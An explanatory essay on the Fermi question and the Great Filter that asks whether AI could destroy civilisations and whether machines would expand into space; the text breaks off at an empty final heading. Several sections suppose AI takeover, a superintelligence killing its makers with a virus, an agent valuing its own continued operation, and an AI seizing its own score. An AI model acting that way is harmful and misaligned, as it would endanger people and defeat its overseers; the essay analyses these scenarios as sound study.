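# Would a civilisation that builds AI expand into space, and does AI risk depend on human-like AI?

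## What is the argument from the silent sky?

The argument from the silent sky starts from the fact that astronomers have found no civilisation besides our own, and ends in an estimate of how likely a civilisation at our stage is to survive and spread to other stars. Some writers have concluded from it that artificial intelligence destroys the civilisations that build it, and others that AI cannot be what destroys them. Both groups draw on older work on aliens and space travel, in which AI plays little or no part.

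### The Fermi question

Why do we see no sign of other civilisations, although the galaxy is old and has many planets? This is the Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950. In 1984 Jones wrote to the three colleagues who had been at the table and collected their memories in *Where Is Everybody?*. They remembered Fermi's wording differently, and Edward Teller thought that little came of the conversation. But Herbert York recalled that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of earthlike planets, of life and of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have reached us long ago and many times over.

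Most people call the puzzle the Fermi paradox. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that Fermi doubted only whether interstellar travel was feasible. He attributes the bolder claim, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", to Michael Hart, who published it in 1975. Gray seems right about Hart. His reading of Fermi is less certain because it relies heavily on York's memory of how the conversation ended, which York had told Jones to discount. The puzzle stands whatever its name, as *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) argues in reply.

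Hart argued that intelligent beings would eventually achieve space travel and fill the galaxy, and that a few million years would be enough. In 1980 Frank Tipler made the argument with self-replicating probes instead of colonists. These spacecraft, also called von Neumann probes, build copies of themselves from material they find. Tipler calculated that they could cover the galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of the day. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) estimates about twenty million years for probes that travel at one per cent of the speed of light, and a couple of million at ten per cent. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so any of these figures leaves plenty of time.

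The silence consists of two observations. Nobody has detected a civilisation elsewhere, and no civilisation has occupied our solar system. The first is weaker evidence because searches are still limited. Czech, MacMahon and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*, describe a system that looks for artificial radio signals during a South African telescope's ordinary observations. It adds about 29,000 new stars a month but listens to each for under five minutes. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) sets limits on how common steady transmitters are between 2 and 4 gigahertz. Fewer than about 15 in 100,000 of the roughly Sun-like stars in its main test have one stronger than a billion watts per hertz. For transmitters a hundred times weaker, the limit is about 5 stars in 100, so they could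 be fairly common nearby and still have gone undetected. The limits allow for one detection that might be a transmitter. Mogensen (2026), in *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*, reported that a radio search of the comet also found nothing.

The second observation carries more weight. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *The Great Filter* (1998) that we would know if advanced life had settled Earth, taken Jupiter apart or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, though a small colony among the asteroids would be hard to spot. Lifeless physical processes alone also give astronomers a very good explanation of the stars and galaxies they see.

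### The Great Filter

Hanson turned the silence into an argument about the future. The essay divides the route from dead matter to an expanding civilisation into nine steps, and admits that the list is incomplete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
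7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
9. expansion on a scale that transforms whole star systems

The path from dead matter to a civilisation spreading through space could have begun around an enormous number of stars, but as far as anyone can see, it has not been completed around any of them. So at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes completing the path very unlikely the Great Filter. The filter is early if it acts before our stage of development and late if it acts after.

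A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Let $N$ be the number of stars from which an expanding civilisation could have come into our view by now, $p_{\text{past}}$ the chance that a given star produces a civilisation like ours, and $p_{\text{future}}$ the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand. The expected number of expansions in view is

$$N \times p_{\text{past}} \times p_{\text{future}}.$$

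We see none, so this product is probably not much larger than one. Hanson puts the number of stars at $10^{21}$, so the two chances multiplied together come to about $10^{-21}$ at most. If, purely for illustration, one star in a thousand produces a civilisation like ours, then $p_{\text{future}}$ is at most about $10^{-18}$, and our chance of ever spreading to the stars is practically nil. If instead the early steps are so hard that $p_{\text{past}}$ is near $10^{-21}$, the silence puts no limit on $p_{\text{future}}$. An easier past therefore implies a lower upper limit on our chance of spreading. In *Re: The Great Filter*, a mailing-list message that preceded the 1998 version of the essay, Hanson (1996) put the chance of starting a wave of colonisation at 1 in $10^{20}$ if the filter lies ahead.

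Our own existence is poor evidence that the early steps towards life or intelligence are easy, because every observer, however rare observers are, lives on a planet where those steps succeeded. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

The timing of life's history on Earth is also limited evidence of how hard each step was. Hanson imagines a burglar with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, where the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar nearly always fails. In the rare runs that succeed, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the last is a hundred times harder than the third. Past a certain difficulty, the time a lock takes in a successful run shows little about how hard it was. Similarly, a step that took life a few hundred million years on Earth might take thirty billion years or far longer on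 a typical planet.

Fossils on another planet would be more informative. Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile, because if life began independently on two planets around one star, it must have begun on millions of planets across the galaxy, and the early steps could then account for less of the filter. More complex fossils would be worse news, because they would suggest that more of those steps are easy. We don't yet know whether Mars ever had life. *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (NASA JPL, 2025) describes a rock sample collected by the Perseverance rover as the mission's best candidate for signs of ancient microbes. A rover also found organic molecules on another Martian rock. Microbes may have made them, but so may chemical reactions that involve no living things, and according to *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026),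 scientists can't tell which until a mission brings samples home. Even Martian microbes would be weak evidence about the filter if they shared an origin with life on Earth, which is possible because rocks may have carried life from one planet to the other.

Hanson guesses that most of the filter is early. About nine hard biological steps would be enough to explain the silence if each took an average of some thirty billion years and only one star in a hundred was suitable. This calculation also includes a one per cent chance that we neither destroy ourselves soon nor ban colonisation for good, so a mostly early filter leaves us some hope of expanding into space but no guarantee.

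A late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation that reaches it. Bostrom notes that asteroid strikes are a poor candidate, because some civilisations would be lucky, and that a thousand-year collapse would not qualify, because the survivors could try again. A technology that nearly every civilisation discovers, and that ruins nearly all of those that do, would fit better. But a late filter need not kill anyone. If travel between the stars is effectively impossible, as Hanson allows it might be, a civilisation could live comfortably at home and never reach step nine. A late filter therefore makes it unlikely that humanity will spread into space, but it dooms humanity only if civilisations fail to spread because of a disaster.

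### Agents, takeovers and catastrophes

AI is one possible late filter in this argument. Bostrom's list of disasters that might end humanity's future includes "superintelligent general artificial intelligence with destructive goals", nuclear war, engineered disease and several others. Whether AI is a filter depends on what exactly goes wrong, and explaining that requires defining a few terms.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome over time. One example is a program that keeps a warehouse stocked by watching sales, placing orders and changing suppliers when one fails. A program that translates a sentence and then stops is at most a marginal case.

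*Misaligned AI* pursues something other than what its makers intended. Suppose the owners of the warehouse wanted shelves full of goods that people buy, but the program pursues only full shelves, so it orders whatever is cheapest. The program isn't malicious, and it may be very good at filling shelves.

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. Having a larger budget and staying switched on help the warehouse program, whatever it is trying to stock. Energy and continued operation are the standard examples because many different goals require them.

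In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control against the will of humans or, on another planet, of whoever built them. For example, the systems that run the power stations, factories and weapons stop obeying orders, and nobody regains control.

An *AI catastrophe* is the extinction or permanent disempowerment of a civilisation through AI, with or without a takeover. If a government used a perfectly obedient AI to design a germ that killed everyone, that would be an AI catastrophe without a takeover.

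*Expansion* is lasting spread to other star systems, by living beings or by machines. A self-replicating probe that reached the next star and copied itself there would count. Voyager 1 has left the solar system but does not count, because it will not settle or build anything. *Visible expansion* is expansion that present telescopes would detect, or that would already have reached us.

### When the machines outlive their makers

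The Great Filter concerns the end of all technological activity on a planet more than the extinction of the species that built the civilisation there. Hanson's colonists can be machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, and nothing in his nine steps requires the species that reached step eight to be the one that takes step nine. If a planet's inhabitants died but their machines kept mining, repairing and building, those machines could still fill the galaxy.

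Discussions of catastrophe often treat the two events as one. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. An AI that outlived humanity would arguably be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an event that left no human alive might not meet the first half of the definition.

To matter to this argument, machines that outlive their builders would also have to maintain and replace themselves until they launch something that can do the same elsewhere. A solar farm that runs for thirty years after the last engineer dies makes no difference on the timescale of a galaxy.

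Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects that civilisations that build AI would not expand into space. In Dougan's account, intelligent species gain control over their own reproduction and dwindle. Machines fill in for the missing people but, because they are only tools, stop when the last of their makers is gone. Dougan takes the silent sky as evidence for this, reasoning that if machines became conscious, we would see them colonising the universe.

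### Two assumptions

Dougan's inference depends on the assumption that a conscious machine would spread where we could see it. It also depends on the assumption that a machine would carry on only if it were conscious, and would otherwise stop as a tool does. This leaves out machines that feel nothing but copy themselves anyway. Much of the reasoning about AI and the silent sky depends on broader versions of these two assumptions.

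The first assumption is that a civilisation with AI expands. Hanson and Bostrom both argue for this, chiefly because space holds most of the resources and a single expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a counterargument by Popov, that AI would make a civilisation's decisions more rational and so suppress expansion if the motive was mainly prestige or romance. The paper rejects this as a general rule because what is rational depends on one's goals, and says it is hard to see why a civilisation with AI and self-running industry would not send out at least quiet probes. The silence is evidence only about expansion that we would notice, and quiet probes could count as expansion without being visible.

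The second assumption is that a dangerous AI is a human-like agent with ambitions of its own. "Human-like" can mean having general intelligence, lasting goals, a drive to survive, a wish to dominate, or consciousness. A machine could have one of these without the rest. The warehouse program, for example, has a lasting goal but may have none of the other traits.

On one imaginary planet, an AI takes control, its makers die out, and the AI builds self-replicating probes. The probes travel at one per cent of the speed of light and spread throughout the galaxy within about twenty million years. On another imaginary planet, rival states use AI to design weapons and choose targets. The AI does what its users ask and has no goals of its own. The war kills everybody, and nothing is left that would build probes.

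If an AI had ended its civilisation and then expanded into space even once in our galaxy, long enough ago, its machines should be here by now. Their absence is therefore evidence that this has not happened. It is not evidence against AI ending civilisations without expanding afterwards, which could have happened a thousand times without changing what we see in the sky.

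## What has the silence been taken to show about AI?

Writers have drawn three conclusions about AI from the silence:

- AI is the Great Filter, so it will probably destroy us too.
- AI cannot be the Great Filter, because an AI that destroyed its makers would itself spread through space.
- AI probably won't destroy us, because if it destroyed most of the civilisations that built it, we would see the AIs that did so.

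These three conclusions can't all be right, and they all depend on what the machines would do once their makers were gone. The claim that AI probably won't destroy us needs a separate argument, because someone can think that AI is not the filter and still expect it to kill us.

### AI as the filter

The argument that AI is the filter needs four premises:

1. Many civilisations reach our stage.
2. Nearly all of them go on to build powerful AI.
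3. AI brings nearly all of those civilisations to an end.
4. Neither the makers nor their machines spread to other stars. **(Expansion enters here.)**

In 2008 Bostrom named AI as one of several possible late filters. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), Bailey makes a case for AI in particular, mostly by ruling out other candidates.

Bailey, who writes for intelligence analysts, starts with the Copernican principle, which holds that we should treat Earth as a typical rocky planet unless there is evidence otherwise. Bailey infers that life is probably common on planets like ours, so the filter can't be early. This overlooks the observation selection effect, because Earth could be typical of planets with observers and still be very unusual among rocky planets.

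Bailey also uses the doomsday argument, which he takes from the philosopher John Leslie. If everyone who will ever live were lined up in order of birth, you would be at about number 60 billion. If only 100 billion people ever live, you are among the first 60 per cent. If humanity spreads through space and $10^{18}$ people live, you are among the first 0.000006 per cent, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Starting from even odds between the two, Bailey calculates that the chance of expansion is about 0.1 per cent, but he uses $10^{14}$ people by mistake. With $10^{18}$, the chance is about one in ten million. The argument is controversial, partly because philosophers disagree about who counts as an observer. It also isn't specific to AI, since it would make any early end to humanity more likely.

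Could natural disasters be the filter instead? Bailey borrows a model from Milan Ćirković to show why our own past is a poor guide to how common they are. Let $P(C)$ be the chance that a catastrophe strikes a planet and $P(Q)$ the chance that the planet has observers later anyway. The model assumes that a planet without the catastrophe certainly has observers. The chance that a planet with observers has the catastrophe in its past is then

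$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(Q)\,P(C)}{1 - P(C) + P(Q)\,P(C)},$$

where $E$ means that observers exist. Suppose the catastrophe strikes half of all planets, and one stricken planet in ten has observers later. Then only one in eleven of the planets with observers has the catastrophe in its past, and most observers would think it much rarer than it is.

Bailey concludes that natural disasters are less likely to be the filter, but the model implies that they may be more common than our past suggests, which weakens his conclusion. Better support comes from an estimate that puts the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000. That is at most about 1.4 per cent over two centuries, so natural disasters are unlikely to stop nearly every civilisation soon after it reaches our stage.

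That leaves disasters that civilisations bring on themselves. Bailey thinks climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond to. He also thinks nuclear weapons are an unlikely filter because they are hard to build, their owners fear retaliation, and humanity has survived them so far. AI worries him more, because it spreads easily and nobody fully understands how it behaves. One of his examples is an image generator that produced a zombie-like woman when someone asked for the opposite of Marlon Brando.

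Our survival so far is weak evidence about how dangerous nuclear weapons are, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it. Bailey makes the same argument about asteroids. Even if AI were the deadliest candidate for the filter, it would be the filter only if the machines also didn't expand into space.

Garrett (2024), a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, describes in more detail how AI might end a civilisation in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He sees a race between AI and the settlement of other planets. A civilisation on one planet can lose everything in a single disaster. One with self-sufficient settlements on several planets could survive the loss of one, learn from it, and test dangerous AI at remote outposts. But AI advances mainly through data and computing power, while space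 travel needs a great deal of energy, better materials and ways to keep people healthy. Garrett thinks AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement might take many decades or centuries. He expects other civilisations to face the same gap, so nearly all of them would build such an AI while they still lived on one planet.

He describes two ways this could end a civilisation. Rival groups might use AI in their weapons before it became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than its makers. Its rapid decisions could then turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed both the makers and their machines. Alternatively, a superintelligent AI might decide that living beings use too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

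From this timing Garrett concludes that a civilisation typically sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this figure into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are transmitting at any one time:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_t \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of planets per system that could support life. Of those planets, $f_l$ is the fraction on which life appears, $f_i$ is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and $f_t$ is the fraction of those that produce advanced technology. $L$ is the number of years a civilisation transmits. Garrett sets the product of the first three terms at 0.1 and the product of $f_l$, $f_i$ and $f_t$ also at 0.1, which he calls optimistic. This gives $N \approx 0.01L$, or one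 or two civilisations transmitting at a time. Radio telescopes cover such small patches of sky that they would probably miss them.

Garrett's estimate that civilisations last 100 to 200 years comes from his assumptions about AI. The failed searches are consistent with that estimate but don't confirm it, because they are also consistent with a very long lifetime. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for the three uncertain fractions that are many orders of magnitude below his. If their product were one in a trillion, ours would almost certainly be the only civilisation in the galaxy, even if civilisations lasted a million years.

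His optimistic figures also create a problem for the idea that AI is the filter. If $N$ is about $0.01L$, a new civilisation starts transmitting every hundred years on average. At that rate, the galaxy would have produced about fifty million civilisations in the past five billion years. Short lifetimes would explain why we don't hear them, but not why none of them left behind machines that reached us. Even if just one in a million had done so, there would have been fifty expansions.

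Garrett accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Because astronomers see no galaxy-wide civilisations, he infers that something halts technical civilisations within a few centuries, and he writes of the end of both biological and machine civilisations. A nuclear war could end both. But a superintelligent AI that killed its makers with a virus would survive them, and Garrett gives no reason why it would not then expand into space. Such an AI could also reach Mars more easily than people could, so settling other planets would protect people less against a hostile AI than against a war.

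Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI and faster settlement of space. Both might be sensible, but his own argument makes them look unpromising. If AI has ended nearly all of fifty million civilisations, many of them presumably saw the danger and tried the same things. We would need a reason to think our attempt would go better.

### Why an expanding AI would not be the filter

The argument that AI cannot be the filter takes the opposite view of what the machines would do:

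1. The Great Filter is whatever keeps nearly all dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space.
2. Machines alone could be such a civilisation.
3. An AI that destroyed its makers would go on to spread through space. **(Expansion enters here.)**

If these premises hold, a planet where AI kills its makers has still passed through the whole filter, so their deaths do not help explain why the galaxy looks empty. The first two premises come from a 1998 essay by Hanson, who placed the filter before "expanding lasting life" and allowed the colonists to be machines.

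Hanson did not draw this consequence for AI in 1998. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) asks which disasters could still lie ahead if some of the filter does. He measures the filter in powers of ten. None of the more than $10^{20}$ stars that astronomers can see has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the whole filter covers at least twenty powers of ten. If even a tenth of it is still ahead, that part covers at least two powers of ten, or a factor of a hundred, so our chance of starting a visible expansion is below one per cent.

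Many readers would blame the silence on unfriendly AI, a common name for misaligned AI powerful enough to be catastrophic. Hanson credits Katja Grace, who made the point in the same month, with seeing that this can't be right if the AI would leave a visible mark on the universe, because "we'd see the paperclips out there." The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything within its reach into them.

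*Beware future filters* applies the same test to other dangers. Descendants whose values we would find repellent could still fill the galaxy. Grey goo, tiny self-copying machines that consume everything around them, would also be visible if it spread quickly from star to star. That leaves slow-spreading grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, hostile aliens, and a totalitarian government that ends growth. All of these seem unlikely to Hanson. He concludes that either the whole filter is behind us or some danger, on this list or not, is far worse than it looks.

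Hanson's argument excludes only an AI that takes over and then expands visibly. AI could still play a part in several of the dangers that remain, such as an engineered pandemic or a totalitarian government that keeps its citizens under permanent surveillance.

In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter*, which first appeared in 2012, Lewis (2015) points out that we have neither seen an unfriendly AI nor been wiped out by one. Our survival matters as well as the lack of sightings, because an AI travelling at nearly the speed of light might arrive almost as soon as its light did. Astronomers would then have little chance to see it coming, but it would have wiped us out.

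Lewis also argues that many people who worry about the future hold two beliefs that are in tension, that most of the filter lies ahead and that an AI takeover is the greatest danger. Suppose that a tenth of all civilisations at our stage ended in an AI that went on to expand. If a million civilisations in our galaxy had reached our stage long ago, a hundred thousand AIs would have set out to fill it. We see none, so hardly any civilisations can have reached our stage, and most of the filter must be behind us. If most of the filter is instead ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails to expand, so expanding AIs must be very rare and something else must be stopping almost all of these civilisations. Someone who becomes more confident in a late filter should therefore fear an expanding AI less.

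AI could still be dangerous. Lewis allows that a planet might have one chance in $10^{100}$ of producing intelligent life, and that intelligent life might have only one chance in ten of surviving the development of superintelligent AI. On those figures, AI would kill nine out of ten civilisations, but the sky would be empty because intelligent life almost never arises.

The premise that the AI would expand is the obvious weak point. Suppose its programmers gave it a score to maximise, and it took over the computer that kept the score and set it to the maximum. It might then have no reason to expand into space. An AI like this could kill its makers and stay on its planet indefinitely, and from a distance the planet would look dead.

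One answer is that nearly all of the AIs that ever took over a planet would have to stay at home to explain the silence, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Another is that even an AI with a purely local goal may have reason to send out probes. To be as certain as possible of success, it may watch for rivals, or at least make sure that nobody undoes its work. An AI built to destroy its own sun, for example, might send something back to check that the sun was still destroyed.

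An AI's probes could also outlast it. In a comment on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016), a reader called turchin argues that an AI that eventually broke down might already have launched probes that could copy themselves but not change. Whatever went wrong with the AI would not affect these probes. If many AIs had broken down before our time, turchin thinks at least one would have launched such probes first.

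These answers are strong if there have been many AIs with varied goals, but much weaker if there have been only a few, or if advanced AIs all tend to stop for the same reason. Nobody has observed such an AI, so the premise that it would expand depends on theories about what goals it would have.

### From an empty sky to a low risk

The most optimistic conclusion also assumes that an AI would expand, but it starts from a crowded galaxy:

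1. Many civilisations have reached our stage.
2. If AI were likely to destroy its makers, it would have done so on many planets.
3. An AI that had destroyed its makers would expand where we could see it. **(Expansion enters here.)**
4. We see no such AI.

The silence seems to imply that AI seldom destroys its makers and probably won't destroy us. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a forum post addressed to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI risk organisation, makes a version of this argument. According to the post, the Fermi question provides the only data for testing claims about dangerous superhuman AI without building one. If life is not unique to Earth, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should have left traces we could find. Since astronomers see no AIs turning galaxies into paperclips, the post suggests that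 unfriendly AI may not be the most dangerous threat to our existence.

This claim is weaker than it may appear, because unfriendly AI could be the second-greatest danger and still be very dangerous. The post also assumes that civilisations are common, which the silence gives us reason to doubt.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two rules of thumb, that humanity is probably not special and that long-running trends tend to continue. If AI keeps improving, it may become smarter than us in every way and take the Earth for its own purposes. If its growth then continued, it would use so much energy that a star might suddenly brighten, dim or disappear. Anything that can happen here has probably happened in countless other places, but astronomers see no stars behaving like this. The author concludes that either we are unique or the trend flattens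 out before an AI becomes visible from afar, and prefers the second explanation.

The essay argues that even if expanding civilisations move too fast for anyone to see them coming, one that arose long ago in our local group of galaxies should have reached us by now. The group contains over a trillion stars, many of them as old as the Sun, and is only about twenty million light years across. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light could cross it in a small fraction of the universe's age.

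A well-behaved AI would probably expand into space, as a hostile one would. People who survived the invention of AI would have much the same uses for energy and materials as an AI that had killed its makers, and their AI would help them get both. In the discussion below *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a reader points out that we see no sign of these surviving civilisations either. Anyone who infers from the absence of hostile AIs that AI seldom kills its makers could equally infer from the absence of survivors that civilisations seldom survive AI. The silence is evidence against every kind of visible expansion, with or without AI, but we can learn very little from it about which kind a civilisation like ours is likely to produce.

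The same reader shows how easily the argument can be reversed, but says the reversed version is no better. It runs that some civilisations among the vast number of stars we can see must have wanted to expand, and none reached us, so something must have destroyed them, and AI is a likely cause. The reader objects that the AIs should have expanded after destroying their makers. The reader concludes that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed, and that civilisations are extremely rare.

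The essay objects that this would make us very unusual, which would need explaining. But if civilisations are rare enough, almost all of them will find themselves alone, and each could raise the same objection.

The optimistic argument would be stronger if hostile AI were much easier to see than well-behaved AI, and there is some reason to think it is easier to see. A hostile AI doesn't have to look after the species that made it, and it has no reason to spare inhabited planets. A well-behaved AI might leave other civilisations' solar systems alone, so it could in principle have spread around us without our noticing. Our untouched solar system is therefore slightly better evidence against hostile AIs than against well-behaved ones.

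The difference is probably small, though. Most star systems may have nobody in them, so a rule against disturbing inhabited planets would barely slow an AI down. It might even have extra reasons to hurry, such as securing resources before a hostile AI could. If its makers wanted to build large structures around uninhabited stars, these should be as visible as anything a hostile AI would build. To escape notice, a well-behaved AI would have to leave nearly all the stars we can see looking natural, and protecting inhabited planets would not obviously require that.

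*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* also admits in the discussion that an AI could destroy humanity and then disappear before it reached the stars, but says that the window for this is narrow. The essay's own numbers suggest that it is wide. They allow energy use to grow by five to seven orders of magnitude, to between a hundred thousand and ten million times its present level, before some unknown limit stops it. An AI would need far less than that to take over one planet, and humanity already has enough energy to kill everyone on Earth. Even if something always stops civilisations before they become visible from other stars, it could happen long after the AI had killed its makers.

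## Could a civilisation with AI spread through the galaxy, and would we see it?

An AI that killed its makers could arrive here only if machines can travel between stars. No known law of physics rules this out, and the trip would take surprisingly little energy. But nobody has built such machines yet. A civilisation that had them could spread a long way before we detected it with our telescopes.

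### Probes that copy themselves

To build a separate ship for every star in the galaxy, a civilisation would need hundreds of billions of ships. With self-replicating probes it has to launch only the first few. Each probe then goes through the same cycle:

1. It coasts to a nearby star, which takes decades or centuries, and brakes.
2. It lands on an asteroid, where the weak gravity makes material easy to lift.
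3. It sets up solar collectors and starts to mine and refine the rock.
4. It makes tools, and with them a factory.
5. The factory builds new probes, copies the blueprints into them and launches them towards other stars.

Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-copying probe in 1980, which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) summarise in *Eternity in six hours*. The probe would run on nuclear fusion and need only basic AI. The part that copied itself would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly.

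Distance limits the spread of self-copying probes more than copying does. If every probe makes two more, the 38th generation outnumbers the roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Suppose the probes travel at one per cent of the speed of light between stars ten light years apart, and spend 500 years at each stop building the next probes. Each hop then takes 1,500 years in total, so crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 10,000 hops, or 15 million years.

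Hart estimated that a civilisation could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years, assuming its ships travelled at a tenth of light speed and it never paused to build new ones. Tipler's estimate is much longer, at 300 million years, because he assumed much slower rockets.

The energy is easy to work out. A 10 kg probe at one per cent of light speed, which is 3 million metres per second, carries

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ joules}.$$

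A one-gigawatt power station produces that much energy in about half a day. Reaching ten per cent of light speed would take a hundred times as much. A real launch would need more, since no launcher is perfectly efficient and the probe also needs a way to brake, but humanity could already supply the energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a hypothetical civilisation that sends one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for every suitable target within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

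### What AI adds

Machines would be easier to send between stars than people. A crewed starship has to carry air, food and heavy shielding, and its society has to hold together for centuries. A machine can lie dormant on the way, and its makers can send a hundred copies and still succeed if they lose ninety.

The probe's builders can't control it from home, however. Even from the nearest star, a message home and the reply would take more than eight years, so the probe has to run its own mine and factory and deal with whatever goes wrong. AI matters most for this work. A more capable AI could cope with a wider range of asteroids and breakdowns, but superintelligence isn't required, since bacteria copy themselves with no intelligence at all.

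AI could also run the industry that builds the first probes. Just to keep itself running, an AI that had killed its makers would need mines, factories and power stations that worked without people. It would then already have much of what a self-replicating probe needs, but it would still have to fit all of that into something small enough to launch.

### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies. They assume that anything living things already do is feasible, and that machines can eventually take over any task people can perform.

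Their plan begins on Mercury, where robots use power from one square kilometre of solar panels to mine material, launch it into space and make it into mirrors. The mirrors beam back more power, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, the robots take Mercury apart in 31 years, doing most of the work in the last four. The mirrors then form a *Dyson sphere*, a swarm of collectors around a star that captures much of its light.

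Electromagnetic guns then fire probes straight at other galaxies. The replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, weighs 30 grams. An acorn can weigh just one gram and still grow into an oak tree. Nearly all the rest of the probe is a rocket for braking on arrival. The table shows how long the whole Dyson sphere would have to power the launches to send probes to every galaxy in reach.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
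|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last column uses Freitas's 500-tonne machine, with rockets scaled up to match. Even then, the launches take less time than has passed since the last ice age.

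If humans could do this, so could others, and we then have to explain the silence from many galaxies besides our own. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, the number would be 388 million. Anyone who explains the silence by disasters must therefore explain why disasters struck in all of those galaxies before any probes were launched.

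### What nobody has shown yet

The largest gap is closed self-replication, in which a machine makes every part of its copy from local material. Nobody has built a machine that can do this with rock and sunlight. Computer chips are probably the hardest part to make, because they require some of the most complicated factories on Earth. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, SpaceX's plans for data centres in orbit include one day making solar panels and radiators on the Moon, but the chips would come from a factory in Texas.

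The same paper suggests that partial replication would be enough, with probes that repair themselves and carry spare parts. This might work for a small network, but not for the billion probes the paper estimates. If probes can't make chips, their descendants have to share the supply originally sent from home, which soon runs out. To grow from ten thousand probes to a billion, they must be able to make every essential part themselves.

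Braking is the next difficulty. The equation for a rocket near light speed is

$$\frac{\Delta v}{c} = \tanh\left(\frac{v_e}{c} \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}\right),$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed to lose, $c$ the speed of light, $v_e$ the effective speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass before braking and $m_1$ the mass after it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a fission rocket with an exhaust speed of about four per cent of light speed. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe must then start about a million times heavier than the replicator it delivers. If the exhaust were half as fast, it would have to start about a trillion times heavier, and a 30-gram replicator would need a rocket of some 30 million tonnes.

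Braking from one per cent of light speed is far easier. With the same fission rocket, a 10 kg probe would need only about 3 kg of extra mass. No such engine exists, let alone one small enough for this probe, and chemical rockets could not do the job. Magnetic sails, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, might need no fuel.

Dust is a danger at very high speed. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits like a grenade. The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is

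$$R = e^{dA\rho},$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the number of dangerous specks in a given volume. For the farthest galaxies and a probe one square centimetre across, Armstrong and Sandberg get 31, so they plan on sending 40. But with ten times as much dust, $R$ would be about 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

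Our galaxy contains more dust than the space between galaxies, but the distances are much shorter and a probe can travel slowly. At one per cent of light speed, a speck must weigh over a hundred thousand times as much to do the same damage.

The machines must also keep working for centuries. At one per cent of light speed, the trip to the nearest star would take more than 400 years, while our longest-running spacecraft have worked for about half a century. Sending many copies protects against chance failures, but not against a design fault that they all share.

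A slow spread through one galaxy is much more plausible than a fast one across the universe. It depends mainly on very durable machines that can make every part of their own copies, and living things show that self-copying, at least, is possible. A slow spread is also enough to support the argument that AI is not the filter, because probes travelling at one per cent of light speed would have had time to cross the galaxy hundreds of times.

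### Rebuilt galaxies

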